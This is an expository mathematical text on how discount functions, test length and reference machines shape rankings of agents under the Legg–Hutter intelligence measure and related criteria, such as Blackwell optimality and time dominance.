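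For any computable policy, one can construct a dogmatic prior, a set of starting beliefs that makes AIXI follow that policy. On the machine that defines this prior, a short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever ("hell") once it deviates. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, AIXI assigns this environment a probability of about 99%, so it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating and keeps to the policy. Its experience can't correct this belief, because the environment looks completely normal to an agent that never deviates.

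The policy can be one that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. AIXI with the dogmatic prior will then also score close to the minimum on that machine. (The minimum is slightly above 0, because some environments pay rewards whatever the agent does.)

AIXI can also score badly because of the evaluator's machine. Suppose AIXI uses an ordinary machine, but the evaluator's machine gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment. In that environment, the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

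Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, they can construct a machine on which all policies get the same score. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", whereas Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it does not depend on any subjective criteria.

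Dropping the weights on environments would avoid the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that no policy would then count as better than another. Without weights, one policy is better only if it does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. This never happens, because wherever two policies first choose different actions that matter to their rewards, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the second's.

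### Memorising the opening

Leike and Hutter's next result depends on time preference. If two policies agree in the first k cycles, their scores can differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls after cycle k. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising what a good policy does in the opening cycles and then repeating a single action forever.

With geometric discounting, that share is γ^k. At γ = 0.5, memorising the first seven actions guarantees a score within 0.01 of the good policy's. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantee takes 459 actions. To memorise them, the agent needs a table with an entry for every history it might encounter. If the environment can respond in two ways in each cycle, the table has 127 entries at γ = 0.5 and more than 10^138 at γ = 0.99. Rote learning therefore becomes infeasible when the evaluator is patient. The original Υ also allows memorising,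 because the expected reward that a policy has yet to collect in a reward-summable environment shrinks towards zero.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up every answer in a huge table and so passes the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Legg and Hutter had already considered Block's objection, and they reply that they don't care how an agent works inside if it can solve a huge range of problems. This is a consistent answer to Block, whose machine gives good answers for the whole test. But the memorising agent may fail at everything after cycle 459, and it scores well because the evaluator gives those cycles almost no weight.

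### Proposals to restrict the machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, for instance by limiting the number of states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but said nobody had found an elegant solution.

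Markus Müller made another attempt in 2010, which Leike and Hutter describe as remarkable but unsuccessful. He tried to weight each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it, and looked for weights that remain stable when the process is repeated, but no such weights exist.

A third proposal is to choose one machine as a starting point and accept another only if each can simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the first machine. Bad machines may also pass this test. With a threshold of 0.001, their dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs descriptions of itself, the policy and the threshold, and these can be short if the policy is to do nothing.

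Agents could also train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will then score highly on any machine. Leike and Hutter's later result gives reason to doubt this. An agent with a dogmatic prior won't try the actions that would reveal its mistake, so training helps only if its policy does so badly in the samples that it has little to lose by deviating. Impatience can help. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if its horizon is a single cycle, because no threat of hell can then deter it.

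These constructions use machines designed to produce these problems. They don't show that two natural machines would rank most agents differently, and an evaluator may reasonably dismiss a machine that gives a very high score to an agent that does nothing. Dismissing a machine is harder when the agents have similar scores. In the running example, a difference of four bits in how two natural machines encode 0.999 could reverse the ranking.

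### Time to learn before the test

Practical tests have to replace the infinite sums in Υ with a limited number of environments and cycles, so their designers can't leave the time preference to an average over all computable environments.

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Bill Hibbard objects that Υ counts rewards from the first step and gives agents no time to learn, whereas people get that time before anyone judges their intelligence. If both agents in the running example get 80 unscored cycles, the exploring agent beats the steady one by 1.0 to 0.9 under every discount function. With only 40 unscored cycles and γ = 0.95, the exploring agent still loses, by 0.30 to 0.9. Allowing time to learn is therefore another way to weight time. It gives the practice period a weight of zero, and someone has to decide how long that period lasts.

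Hibbard avoids this decision by using a prediction game. The agent tries to predict each next bit from an opponent designed to be unpredictable. It beats the opponent if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. In the version for finite machines, level m consists of all opponents with at most m internal states, and the agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it beats every opponent. Hibbard adds a second number t, the cycle after which the agent makes no more mistakes at that level. A lower t indicates more intelligence.

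He describes the pair (m, t) as a finer measure than m alone, which suggests that t matters only for comparing agents at the same level. An agent that reaches level 6 after a million cycles would then rank above one that reaches level 5 after a hundred. An evaluator who needs results within a thousand cycles might well prefer the second agent. The test is also narrower than Υ, since it covers only prediction.

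### Scoring over a fixed period

Hernández-Orallo considers tests that last a fixed amount of physical time. Such tests raise a new problem, because agents work at different speeds. He imagines four students doing a series of similar exercises for half an hour.

| Student | Exercises done | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
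| 4 (answers at random) | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

Ranking the students by number of correct answers reverses their order by share correct. Ranking by the total favors speed so strongly that the student who guesses comes first. Speed affects the share only through the extra practice a fast student gets. In the running example, if a test lasts long enough for the steady agent to complete 100 cycles, an exploring agent of the same speed averages 0.36 and loses. An exploring agent ten times as fast completes 1,000 cycles, averages 0.94 and wins.

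Hernández-Orallo also objects that a random agent's total keeps growing in a longer test if rewards are never negative. He and Dowe therefore propose balanced environments, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected total is 0. They replace the total with the average reward per cycle. This isn't possible with Legg and Hutter's limit, which caps the total at 1, because the average would approach zero as the number of cycles grows.

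An average gives every completed cycle the same weight, but an agent that controls its own speed can exploit this. It can act quickly at random until it has been lucky, and then stop. If the only rewards are 1 and −1, an agent can average about 0.58 in this way with no skill except knowing when to stop. Hernández-Orallo's correction counts only the first n* cycles, where

n* = cycles completed × (time of the last action / total time), rounded down.

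Suppose an agent completes 60 cycles in the first ten minutes and then stops. After 20 minutes the score covers its first 30 cycles, and after an hour its first 10. If it never acts again, the score eventually drops to 0.

The correction favours early success because it removes the most recent cycles. If the exploring agent completes 100 cycles in the first half of a test and then pauses, only its first 50 cycles count. Its average falls from 0.36 to 0.2, although its recent performance was perfect. A steady agent that pauses in the same way keeps its average of 0.9. Hernández-Orallo shows that the correction prevents random agents from profiting in the long run by stopping, but that agents can still gain by timing their actions cleverly. He accepts such timing as part of their behaviour.

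### Tests that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want an "anytime" test, which an examiner can interrupt at any moment to get an approximate score. It should work for agents of any speed and any level of intelligence, and give a better assessment the longer it runs.

They require environments to be reward-sensitive as well as balanced. In a reward-sensitive environment, the agent's choices can always affect its rewards within a set number of actions. This rules out an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the first action and nothing afterwards, which Legg and Hutter's limit permits. The requirement also spreads the opportunities to earn reward over the whole test, so later cycles have more influence than they might in Υ.

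They illustrate the effect of a test's length with two imaginary agents much like the ones in the running example. One is eager and scores better at first, while the other takes more risks to learn and scores better in the end, so the result depends on when the examiner stops.

A longer test reduces the influence of luck, but luck doesn't affect the scores of the steady and exploring agents. For them, a test of 1,000 cycles is better than one of 100 only if the examiner wants to know how they perform over a long period. If the examiner cares about the first 100 cycles, the shorter test already gives the exact answer. "Anytime" can therefore mean that a longer test estimates the same quantity more precisely or that it measures a different quantity, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

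### An approximation with real learning programs

Legg and Veness built a working approximation of Υ, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generate BF programs at random and use each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments get more weight and there is no need to compute K. A random bit determines whether a program's rewards are negated, so an agent that acts randomly has an expected score of 0.

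They could not use the limit on total reward, because there is no way to know whether a program will respect it. They could have used geometric discounting, but considered it wasteful for studying learning over long periods, because the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most, would count the least. Instead, they gave equal weight to every cycle in an episode of fixed length.

They tested six kinds of agent. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

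- Random, which chooses its actions at random.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a more complex model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

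Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes, the learning agents scored lower because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI's rank changed, but the other agents stayed in the same order. Its model seems to learn slowly but to be the most powerful in the end, and Legg and Veness failed in their first attempts to make it score as well in short episodes. When they tried discounting, the results were consistent with those from shorter undiscounted episodes.

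In this experiment, changes to the reference machine affected the ranking less than the length of the episodes did. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols that a cell of the machine's tape could hold and swapped the order of observations and rewards, and the results were qualitatively the same. They describe this as one data point and take it as modest support for the view that a simple, natural machine gives sensible results. These were small changes to a single machine, so the results don't address Leike and Hutter's constructions.

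Episode length may also affect how a designer judges changes to a single agent. In episodes of 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as it put more effort into planning. Letting it use more of its recent history helped only up to a depth of about 8, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure. Legg and Veness suggest that greater depth may help only in longer episodes. If so, a designer who tested with 50,000 cycles would wrongly reject an improvement for an agent meant to run for much longer.

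## Judging agents by the long run

When a ranking depends on the length of the test or on γ, an evaluator can try to avoid choosing a horizon by letting the test last forever or letting γ approach 1. In the running example, both methods rank the exploring agent above the steady one, because it does better over any lifetime longer than 640 cycles and at any γ above about 0.9983. But some other pairs of agents tie even though one is plainly better, and others keep changing places however patient the evaluator becomes.

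### Average reward

An agent's average reward is the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m as the number of cycles m grows. It is 0.9 for the steady agent and 1.0 for the exploring agent. A late agent earns nothing for the first 1,000 cycles and 1.0 in every cycle after that.

| Cycles so far | Steady agent | Exploring agent | Late agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.936 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.9936 | 0.9 |
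| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.999936 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

From cycle 1,000 on, the exploring agent's total is 936 higher than the late agent's. This fixed lead, divided by an ever larger number of cycles, shrinks to zero, so the two agents' average rewards are equal in the limit. They would still be equal if the late agent took a billion cycles to get started. Hutter notes that no finite opening stretch affects average reward, and calls this both obvious and a problem.

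An agent can also fail infinitely often without lowering its long-run average reward. Suppose an agent earns 0 in every cycle whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 1 in all the others. It fails only 1,000 times in the first million cycles, and its long-run average reward is 1.0.

Average reward is a poor measure of how quickly an agent learns, which Legg and Hutter treat as the mark of intelligence. An agent that tries a billion wrong solutions before it finds the right one has the same long-run average reward as an agent that finds it at once.

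A small risk of permanent loss, on the other hand, can matter a great deal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that average reward can change drastically when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose the steady agent has a one-in-a-million chance in each cycle of slipping and never earning anything again. It will almost certainly slip eventually, so its average reward drops from 0.9 to 0. Its discounted value with γ = 0.999 only drops to about 0.899.

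### The agent that postpones its reward forever

An endless horizon also causes problems in the earlier game, where the agent collects a single reward that grows the longer it waits. In Hutter's version, the reward in cycle k is (k − 1)/k. An agent with a lifetime of 100 cycles does best to collect in the last one, for a reward of 0.99, and an agent with a longer lifetime should wait longer. Hutter calls immortal agents "lazy" because an agent that applies this reasoning to an endless life always waits and earns nothing.

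Average reward can't show that this is a mistake. A single reward averages out to 0 over infinitely many cycles, so an agent that collects 0.99 once has the same average as an agent that never collects anything.

Letting γ approach 1 has the same problem. With geometric weights, waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 is better if k² is smaller than the horizon. The best time to collect is therefore cycle 5 at γ = 0.95, cycle 32 at γ = 0.999 and cycle 317 at γ = 0.99999. Whatever time an agent chooses, a sufficiently patient evaluator would prefer a later one, but waiting forever is worse than all of them.

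### When average and discounted value agree

An evaluator can also measure how well an agent does late in its life by taking the discounted value from cycle k onwards, scaled as before, and letting k grow. Hutter's main theorem is that if this late-life value and the average reward both have limits, the two limits are equal. The theorem holds for any sequence of rewards within fixed bounds, and for any sequence of positive weights that never increases and has a finite total.

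The theorem fails if weights can increase. Suppose an agent earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the evaluator gives odd cycles no weight. The late-life value is then 0 and the average reward is 0.5. Hutter also constructs smoother weights, which rise and fall in ever longer waves. With these, an agent whose average reward is 0.5 has a late-life value of about 0.18, because the weights are high when its rewards are low.

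Whether the limits exist depends on how quickly the evaluator's horizon grows with the agent's age:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the late-life value has a limit whenever the average reward does.
- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward has a limit whenever the late-life value does.

Quadratic weights meet both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does. Geometric weights meet only the second condition, because their horizon stays the same.

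An agent that earns 1 once, 0 twice, 1 three times, 0 four times, and so on has an average reward that approaches 0.5, because each run becomes short compared with everything before it. With γ = 0.95, the horizon stays at 20 cycles while the runs keep getting longer, so the agent's value never settles. It is 0.994 at the start of the run of 99 ones and 0.006 at the start of the run of 100 zeros that follows. With quadratic weights, the horizon at the start of the run of 99 ones is more than 4,800 cycles, which covers about 40 runs, so the ones and zeros largely average out.

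The theorem shows that an evaluator who cares only about settled behaviour need not worry much about the choice of discount function, but it doesn't help one who starts scoring at cycle 1. The exploring agent and the late agent both have an average reward of 1.0 and a late-life value of 1.0, as the theorem requires. These two measures agree because early rewards don't affect either of them. With γ = 0.95, though, the value from cycle 1 is 0.21 for the exploring agent and practically 0 for the late agent.

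Hutter asks whether a learning agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Ignoring early performance is right for that question, but a comparison of intelligence may need to count the reward an agent loses while learning.

### When there is no average

Some agents have no long-run average reward. One example is Hutter's agent with doubling runs, which earns 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times and so on. Its average so far is exactly 1/3 after 3, 15 and 63 cycles, but 0.71 after 7, 0.68 after 31 and 0.67 after 127. Each new run is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

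An evaluator can't use average reward alone to compare this agent with one that earns 0.5 in every cycle. Pitera and Stettner define the long-run average by its lower limit, the lowest level the average keeps returning to. By that measure, the agent with doubling runs scores 1/3 and ranks below the steady agent. By the upper limit, it scores 2/3 and ranks above it. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a discount function, but does have to choose between the pessimistic lower limit and the optimistic upper limit.

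With quadratic weights, late-life value also swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter shows that it approaches 1/2 if the weight in cycle k is 1/(k ln² k), because the horizon then grows faster than the agent's age and covers more and more runs. Whether the evaluator gets an answer therefore still depends on the discount function.

### Blackwell optimality

An evaluator can compare agents at discount factors γ just below 1 instead of in the limit as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every γ close enough to 1. Similarly, the evaluator can rank agent A above agent B if A has the higher value at every γ close enough to 1.

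This breaks the tie between the exploring agent and the late agent. Their values are 0.2 + 0.8γ^80 and γ^1000, which at γ = 0.9999 are 0.994 and 0.905. Both approach 1 as γ does, but the exploring agent's value is higher at every γ below 1.

That comparison is easy because the exploring agent never earns less than the late agent in any cycle. Suppose instead that an abrupt agent earns nothing for 50 cycles and 1.0 in every cycle from then on. The exploring agent earns more than the abrupt agent for the first 50 cycles, less for the next 30, and the same after that. The two agents have the same average reward, but the abrupt agent ranks first because it has the higher value at every γ above about 0.979.

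Writing γ as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the economists' discount rate, shows what decides such cases. If the weight in cycle k is γ^k, without scaling, the agents' values are:

- steady agent: 0.9/ρ
- late agent: 1/ρ − 1,000 + 500,500ρ − …
- exploring agent: 1/ρ − 64 + 2,592ρ − …
- abrupt agent: 1/ρ − 50 + 1,275ρ − …

As γ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the first term outweighs all the others. Its coefficient is the average reward, which puts the steady agent last. If the first coefficients are equal, the ranking depends on the second, which for the other three agents is the total reward they lost before reaching 1.0 per cycle. If the second coefficients are also equal, the ranking depends on the third, and so on, much like ordering words in a dictionary.

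In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) describe a series of criteria that compare policies on different numbers of coefficients, taken in order. The first criterion uses only the average reward, and the second adds the next coefficient, called the bias. In a finite Markov decision process (MDP) with n states, a policy that is best on the first n coefficients is Blackwell-optimal.

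### Why finite processes always give an answer

A stationary policy always responds to the same state in the same way. In a finite MDP, the difference between the values of two stationary policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so their ranking changes only finitely many times as γ rises. Unless the two values are equal at every γ, one policy therefore has the higher value at every γ above the last change.

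Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Their unscaled values are γ/(1 − γ²) and γ²/(1 − γ²). The difference, γ/(1 + γ), is positive at every γ above 0, so the first policy ranks higher even though both have an average reward of 0.5.

The result applies to a given starting state. If the two policies do well in different parts of the environment, their ranking can still depend on where they start.

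Agents that learn may respond differently to the same state at different times, so their policies usually aren't stationary. The argument still works if they have finite memory. An agent's memory and its environment together form a larger system with finitely many states, where the agent's value is again a ratio of polynomials. In principle, this makes it possible to rank any two programs that run on an ordinary computer, in any finite environment and from any starting point.

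For evaluators who care about risk, only a weaker version of this result holds. Pitera and Stettner consider processes in which every state can lead to every other state in a single step. The best policy for a risk-sensitive evaluator may use a different rule in each cycle. But if γ is close enough to 1, repeating its first-cycle rule forever gives the best long-run average under the same attitude to risk. The same is true of the rule for any given later cycle, although γ may have to be even closer to 1.

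### How patient the evaluator has to be

An evaluator could look for a Blackwell-optimal policy by choosing a very high γ and finding the policy with the highest value. This works only if γ is above the last threshold, which Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor. In 2023, they gave a general upper bound on this factor, so any γ above that bound is high enough.

The proof shows that each threshold is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that also has a root at γ = 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last threshold must be at least a minimum distance from 1. That distance depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the probabilities in the process.

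Allamigeon and colleagues improved the guarantee considerably in 2026. If rewards are whole numbers of size at most W, and all probabilities are multiples of 1/M, any ρ below

1 / (4 · W · M^(n−1) · B)

is small enough, where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things (rounded down). They need to compare only policies that differ in a single state. If a policy isn't the best, changing its action in some single state already improves it, so these comparisons are enough to detect every threshold that matters. This gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients, whose roots can't come as close to the limit.

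The MDP version of the running example has 81 states, no chance events, and rewards that are multiples of 0.1, up to 1. The following guarantees apply to it.

| Guarantee | Sufficient horizon, in cycles |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, Blackwell-optimal policy | about 10^8,550 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, Blackwell-optimal policy | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, best average reward | about 3.5 million |
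| Actual threshold | about 600 |

The guarantees are far too conservative here because they have to cover the worst process of a given size, and some processes do require extreme patience. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one, described here with rescaled rewards. An agent at the start can stay there for a reward of 0.5 per cycle or try to advance, which earns 0 in that cycle and succeeds one time in ten. In each of the next three states, it earns 0.5 and has a one in ten chance of advancing; otherwise it returns to the start. Advancing from the third leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1 per cycle forever.

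Reaching the goal takes four successes in a row, which has a one in 10,000 chance. Repeated attempts are worthwhile only for an evaluator with a horizon longer than about 10,000 cycles. Each additional state multiplies this threshold by ten, so with eleven states it is about ten billion cycles. In processes of this kind, the threshold depends on M and n in much the same way as the guarantee does, and a gap remains only in the factor B. The gap between the guarantees and the hardest known cases is wider for processes without chance events.

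The number of states alone gives no guarantee. If its final reward were 0.901 instead of 1.0, the exploring agent would overtake the steady agent only at a horizon of about 56,000 cycles. Bringing the final reward closer to 0.9 raises this horizon without limit. The guarantees therefore also depend on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary.

An evaluator who picks γ = 0.9999 because it seems high enough may therefore get a different ranking from the one in the limit as γ approaches 1. An evaluator who knows the process can avoid this by working out the coefficients directly. But even a correct Blackwell ranking may be of little use. If one agent leads only at horizons above ten billion cycles, someone who needs results within a thousand will reasonably prefer the other.

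### Agents that never stop changing places

A Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist if the process is not finite. Pitera and Stettner mention counterexamples with infinitely many states, which can arise without further assumptions about how the process moves between states. Hutter's agent with a growing reward is one example, because whenever the agent might collect the reward, collecting it at some later time eventually does better.

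Two fixed agents can also have no Blackwell ranking. With the doubling runs above, the ranking against a steady 0.5 keeps reversing as γ approaches 1, but the values differ by less than 0.01. With faster-growing runs, the differences become as large as possible. One example is an agent that earns 1 until cycle 100, 0 until cycle 10,000, 1 until cycle 10^8, 0 until cycle 10^16, and so on, with each turning point the square of the one before.

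| Horizon | Value of this agent | Value of an agent that always earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10^24 | 0.99999999 | 0.5 |

At each of these horizons, nearly all the weight falls within a single run, so the value keeps moving between almost 0 and almost 1 as γ increases, without settling.

Averaging over infinitely many simple environments can have a similar effect to such rewards, which one might dismiss as artificial. Suppose that in each environment, one agent eventually starts earning 1 per cycle and the other earns nothing. Agent A earns from the start in the first environment, agent B earns from cycle 10,000 on in the second, A earns from cycle 10^8 on in the third, and so on, alternating between the two. Each environment on its own has an obvious winner at every γ above 0.

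Let the weights of the environments be 1/4, 3/8, 3/16, 3/32 and so on, halving from the second one onwards. These add up to 1/2 for each agent. At a horizon of 100 cycles, A leads by about 0.25. At a million cycles B leads by 0.12, at ten billion A leads by 0.06, and the lead keeps alternating. What holds in the finite case therefore need not hold for a measure of intelligence that, like Legg and Hutter's, averages over infinitely many environments.

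### Equal weight for every cycle

An evaluator might object that Blackwell's approach still favours early rewards. Suppose one agent earns a single reward of 1 in cycle 1 and another earns the same reward in cycle 2. The first agent has the higher value at every γ below 1, so it ranks higher. An evaluator who wants to give all cycles the same weight should call this a tie.

Economists have studied this problem in connection with generations, where each number in an infinite stream stands for the well-being of one generation and there are moral reasons to treat them all alike. They usually start from two conditions:

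- **Anonymity:** rearranging the rewards of finitely many cycles makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- **Pareto:** a stream is better than another if it has a higher reward in at least one cycle and a lower one in none.

Average reward satisfies anonymity but violates Pareto, because it ranks the exploring agent and the late one equally. Blackwell's ranking satisfies Pareto but violates anonymity. Four results show how hard it is to satisfy both.

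In 1965, in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Peter Diamond ruled out any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies both conditions and is also continuous. Continuity here means that changing every reward by a tiny amount can't overturn a strict preference. The following stream shows the conflict:

0; 0, 1/2; 0, 1/3, 2/3; 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4; …

Suppose we improve this stream by raising its first reward from 0 to 1. By Pareto, the improved stream is strictly better. Suppose instead that we raise every reward in the original's hundredth block by 0.01, so that the block runs from 0.01 to 1 rather than from 0 to 0.99. The result contains the same rewards as the improved stream, with finitely many in a different order, so by anonymity it is just as good. But no reward differs from the original by more than 0.01. We can make this difference as small as we like by using later blocks,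 so a continuous ranking can't put the improved stream strictly above the original.

In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no rule can give every infinite stream a real number as its score and satisfy both anonymity and Pareto, even if continuity isn't required. This is true even if every reward is either 0 or 1.

The proof shows that the scores would need more separate gaps than the number line has room for. Suppose the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed in some order. For each real number x between 0 and 1, define a stream that has a 1 in cycle k if the kth fraction is below x, and a 0 otherwise. Changing one of the stream's zeros to a 1 must raise its score, so each x has a gap between the original score and the raised one. A larger x adds infinitely many ones to the stream, and rearranging a few of them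 shows that its whole gap lies above the gap for the smaller x. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore have its own separate gap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

This rules out a universal intelligence score that is a real number, treats all cycles alike and counts every improvement. It doesn't rule out a ranking without scores, or scores that aren't real numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that a complete ranking with both properties exists. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that certain objects exist without saying how to construct them.

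William Zame's *Can Intergenerational Equity Be Operationalized?* (2007) shows that no such ranking is measurable. Suppose coin tosses determine the rewards of two agents, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the ranking were measurable, the first agent would have a definite probability of ranking above the second. Under anonymity, the order of any finite number of tosses doesn't matter, so by a standard theorem this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second agent has the same probability of ranking above the first. Both probabilities can't be 1, so both are 0 and the agents almost always tie. But then almost every stream would also tie with a copy of itself in which the first reward is higher, which violates Pareto. Zame concludes that the axioms behind nearly all of formal economics can't establish whether such a ranking exists, and that nobody could describe one explicitly.

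In 2010, Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. His paper *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams Comes at the Cost of a Non-Ramsey Set* shows that any complete ranking with both properties would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers. Every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Constructing such a collection requires the axiom of choice, so any ranking that has both properties and that someone can write down must leave some pairs of streams unranked.

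These results concern rankings of all infinite streams, but an evaluator may not need to rank them all. For finite-memory agents in a finite MDP, comparing average reward and breaking ties by bias satisfies both conditions. Rearranging finitely many rewards changes neither number, and an improvement that leaves the average the same always raises the bias. This method ranks the abrupt agent first, the exploring agent second, the late agent third and the steady agent last. It also rightly ties two agents that earn the same single reward in different cycles. The impossibility results start to matter when agents or environments can keep changing forever, as in the example with ever longer runs.

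## Rankings on which different discount functions agree

Average reward and Blackwell's ordering rank agents as a very patient evaluator would. An evaluator could instead keep only the comparisons that come out the same under many discount functions, and leave other pairs of agents unranked. Economists have studied this approach for public investments, where people often disagree about the right discount rate. *Ranking Investment Projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) looks for conditions under which one project is worth more than another at every rate.

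### When one running total never falls behind

Suppose we allow every discount function whose weights never increase from one cycle to the next. Agent A then ranks at least as high as agent B under all of them if and only if A's running total of expected rewards is never below B's.

To prove this, let d_k be A's expected reward in cycle k minus B's, and let D_k be A's lead in total reward after k cycles. Since d_k = D_k − D_(k−1), the difference between the agents' values is

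w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + … = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + (w₃ − w₄)D₃ + ….

This rearrangement is called summation by parts. The weights never increase, so no bracket is negative. If A is never behind, no D_k is negative either, and A's value is at least as high as B's. If A is behind after some cycle k, an evaluator who weighs the first k cycles equally and ignores the rest ranks B higher.

Foster and Mitra prove this for projects that end, but the proof also works for endless streams of rewards between 0 and 1. Stopping the sum at cycle m leaves a term w_m·D_m, where w_m is the weight on cycle m and D_m is the lead in total reward up to that cycle. This term shrinks to zero as m grows, because the lead is at most m and non-increasing weights with a finite total shrink faster than 1/m.

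The result can settle comparisons that are hard to judge from the individual returns. In one of Foster and Mitra's examples, one project returns −2, 2, 3, 4 and 3 in successive periods, and a second returns −6, 3, 4, 6 and 2. The second project earns more in three of the five periods, but the first project's lead in cumulative returns after each period is 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1. Because this lead is never negative, the first project is at least as good under every non-increasing discount function.

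In the running example, the steady agent's lead is 56 at cycle 80 and reaches zero at cycle 640, after which the exploring agent is ahead, so neither agent dominates the other. The proof still shows that every non-increasing discount function that gives no weight to cycles after 640 ranks the steady agent at least as high as the exploring agent.

Dominance ranks some learners. An agent that explores for 80 cycles is never behind one that explores for 100 and then earns the same, so all these evaluators agree with Legg and Hutter that the faster learner is better. But an agent that earns less than its rival in cycle 1 can never dominate it, however much more it earns later as a result, because some evaluators give almost all the weight to cycle 1.

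### Fewer discount functions, more verdicts

If weights can be any positive numbers, including ones that increase over time, all discount functions rank A at least as high as B only if A earns at least as much as B in every cycle. Foster and Mitra show that no weaker condition is enough, because an evaluator could put almost all the weight on any one cycle. Excluding some discount functions makes agreement easier.

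Bøhren and Hansen (1980), in *Capital budgeting with unspecified discount rates*, and Ekern (1981), in *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis*, developed this idea as time dominance. They restrict the shape of the discount function step by step. After requiring the weights to fall, one can also require the function to be convex, meaning that the weights fall by less and less, as geometric and quadratic weights do.

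Applying summation by parts a second time gives the test for convex discount functions. Let E_k = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_k be the sum of A's leads so far. A ranks at least as high under every convex, non-increasing discount function for an endless future exactly when no E_k is negative. This test allows A to be behind for a while if it was far enough ahead earlier.

Each discount function in this table ranks the pairs of reward streams in its own row and in the rows above it, but not those in the rows below.

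| Discount functions | Condition for A to rank at least as high under all of them | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights | A never earns less in any cycle | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Non-increasing | A's running total is never behind | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Non-increasing and convex | The sum of A's leads so far is never negative | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Geometric, any γ | The difference in value is never negative for γ between 0 and 1 | 0.4, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

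In the third row, B leads 2 to 1 after three cycles, so an evaluator with equal weights over three cycles prefers B. With convex weights, A is at least as good as B, because the drop from w₁ to w₂ is at least as large as the drop from w₃ to w₄.

The steady agent still doesn't dominate the exploring agent under convex weights, because the sum of its leads turns negative at cycle 1,239. But every convex discount function that gives no weight to cycles after 1,238 ranks the steady agent higher, whereas for non-increasing weights in general this agreement ended at cycle 640.

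For geometric weights, the difference in value is a polynomial in γ, and the test is whether it stays positive. In the last row of the table, it is 0.4 − γ + γ², apart from scaling. Foster and Mitra use a method of the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, which rewrites the polynomial in terms of γ and 1 − γ:

0.4 − γ + γ² = 0.4(1 − γ)² − 0.2γ(1 − γ) + 0.4γ².

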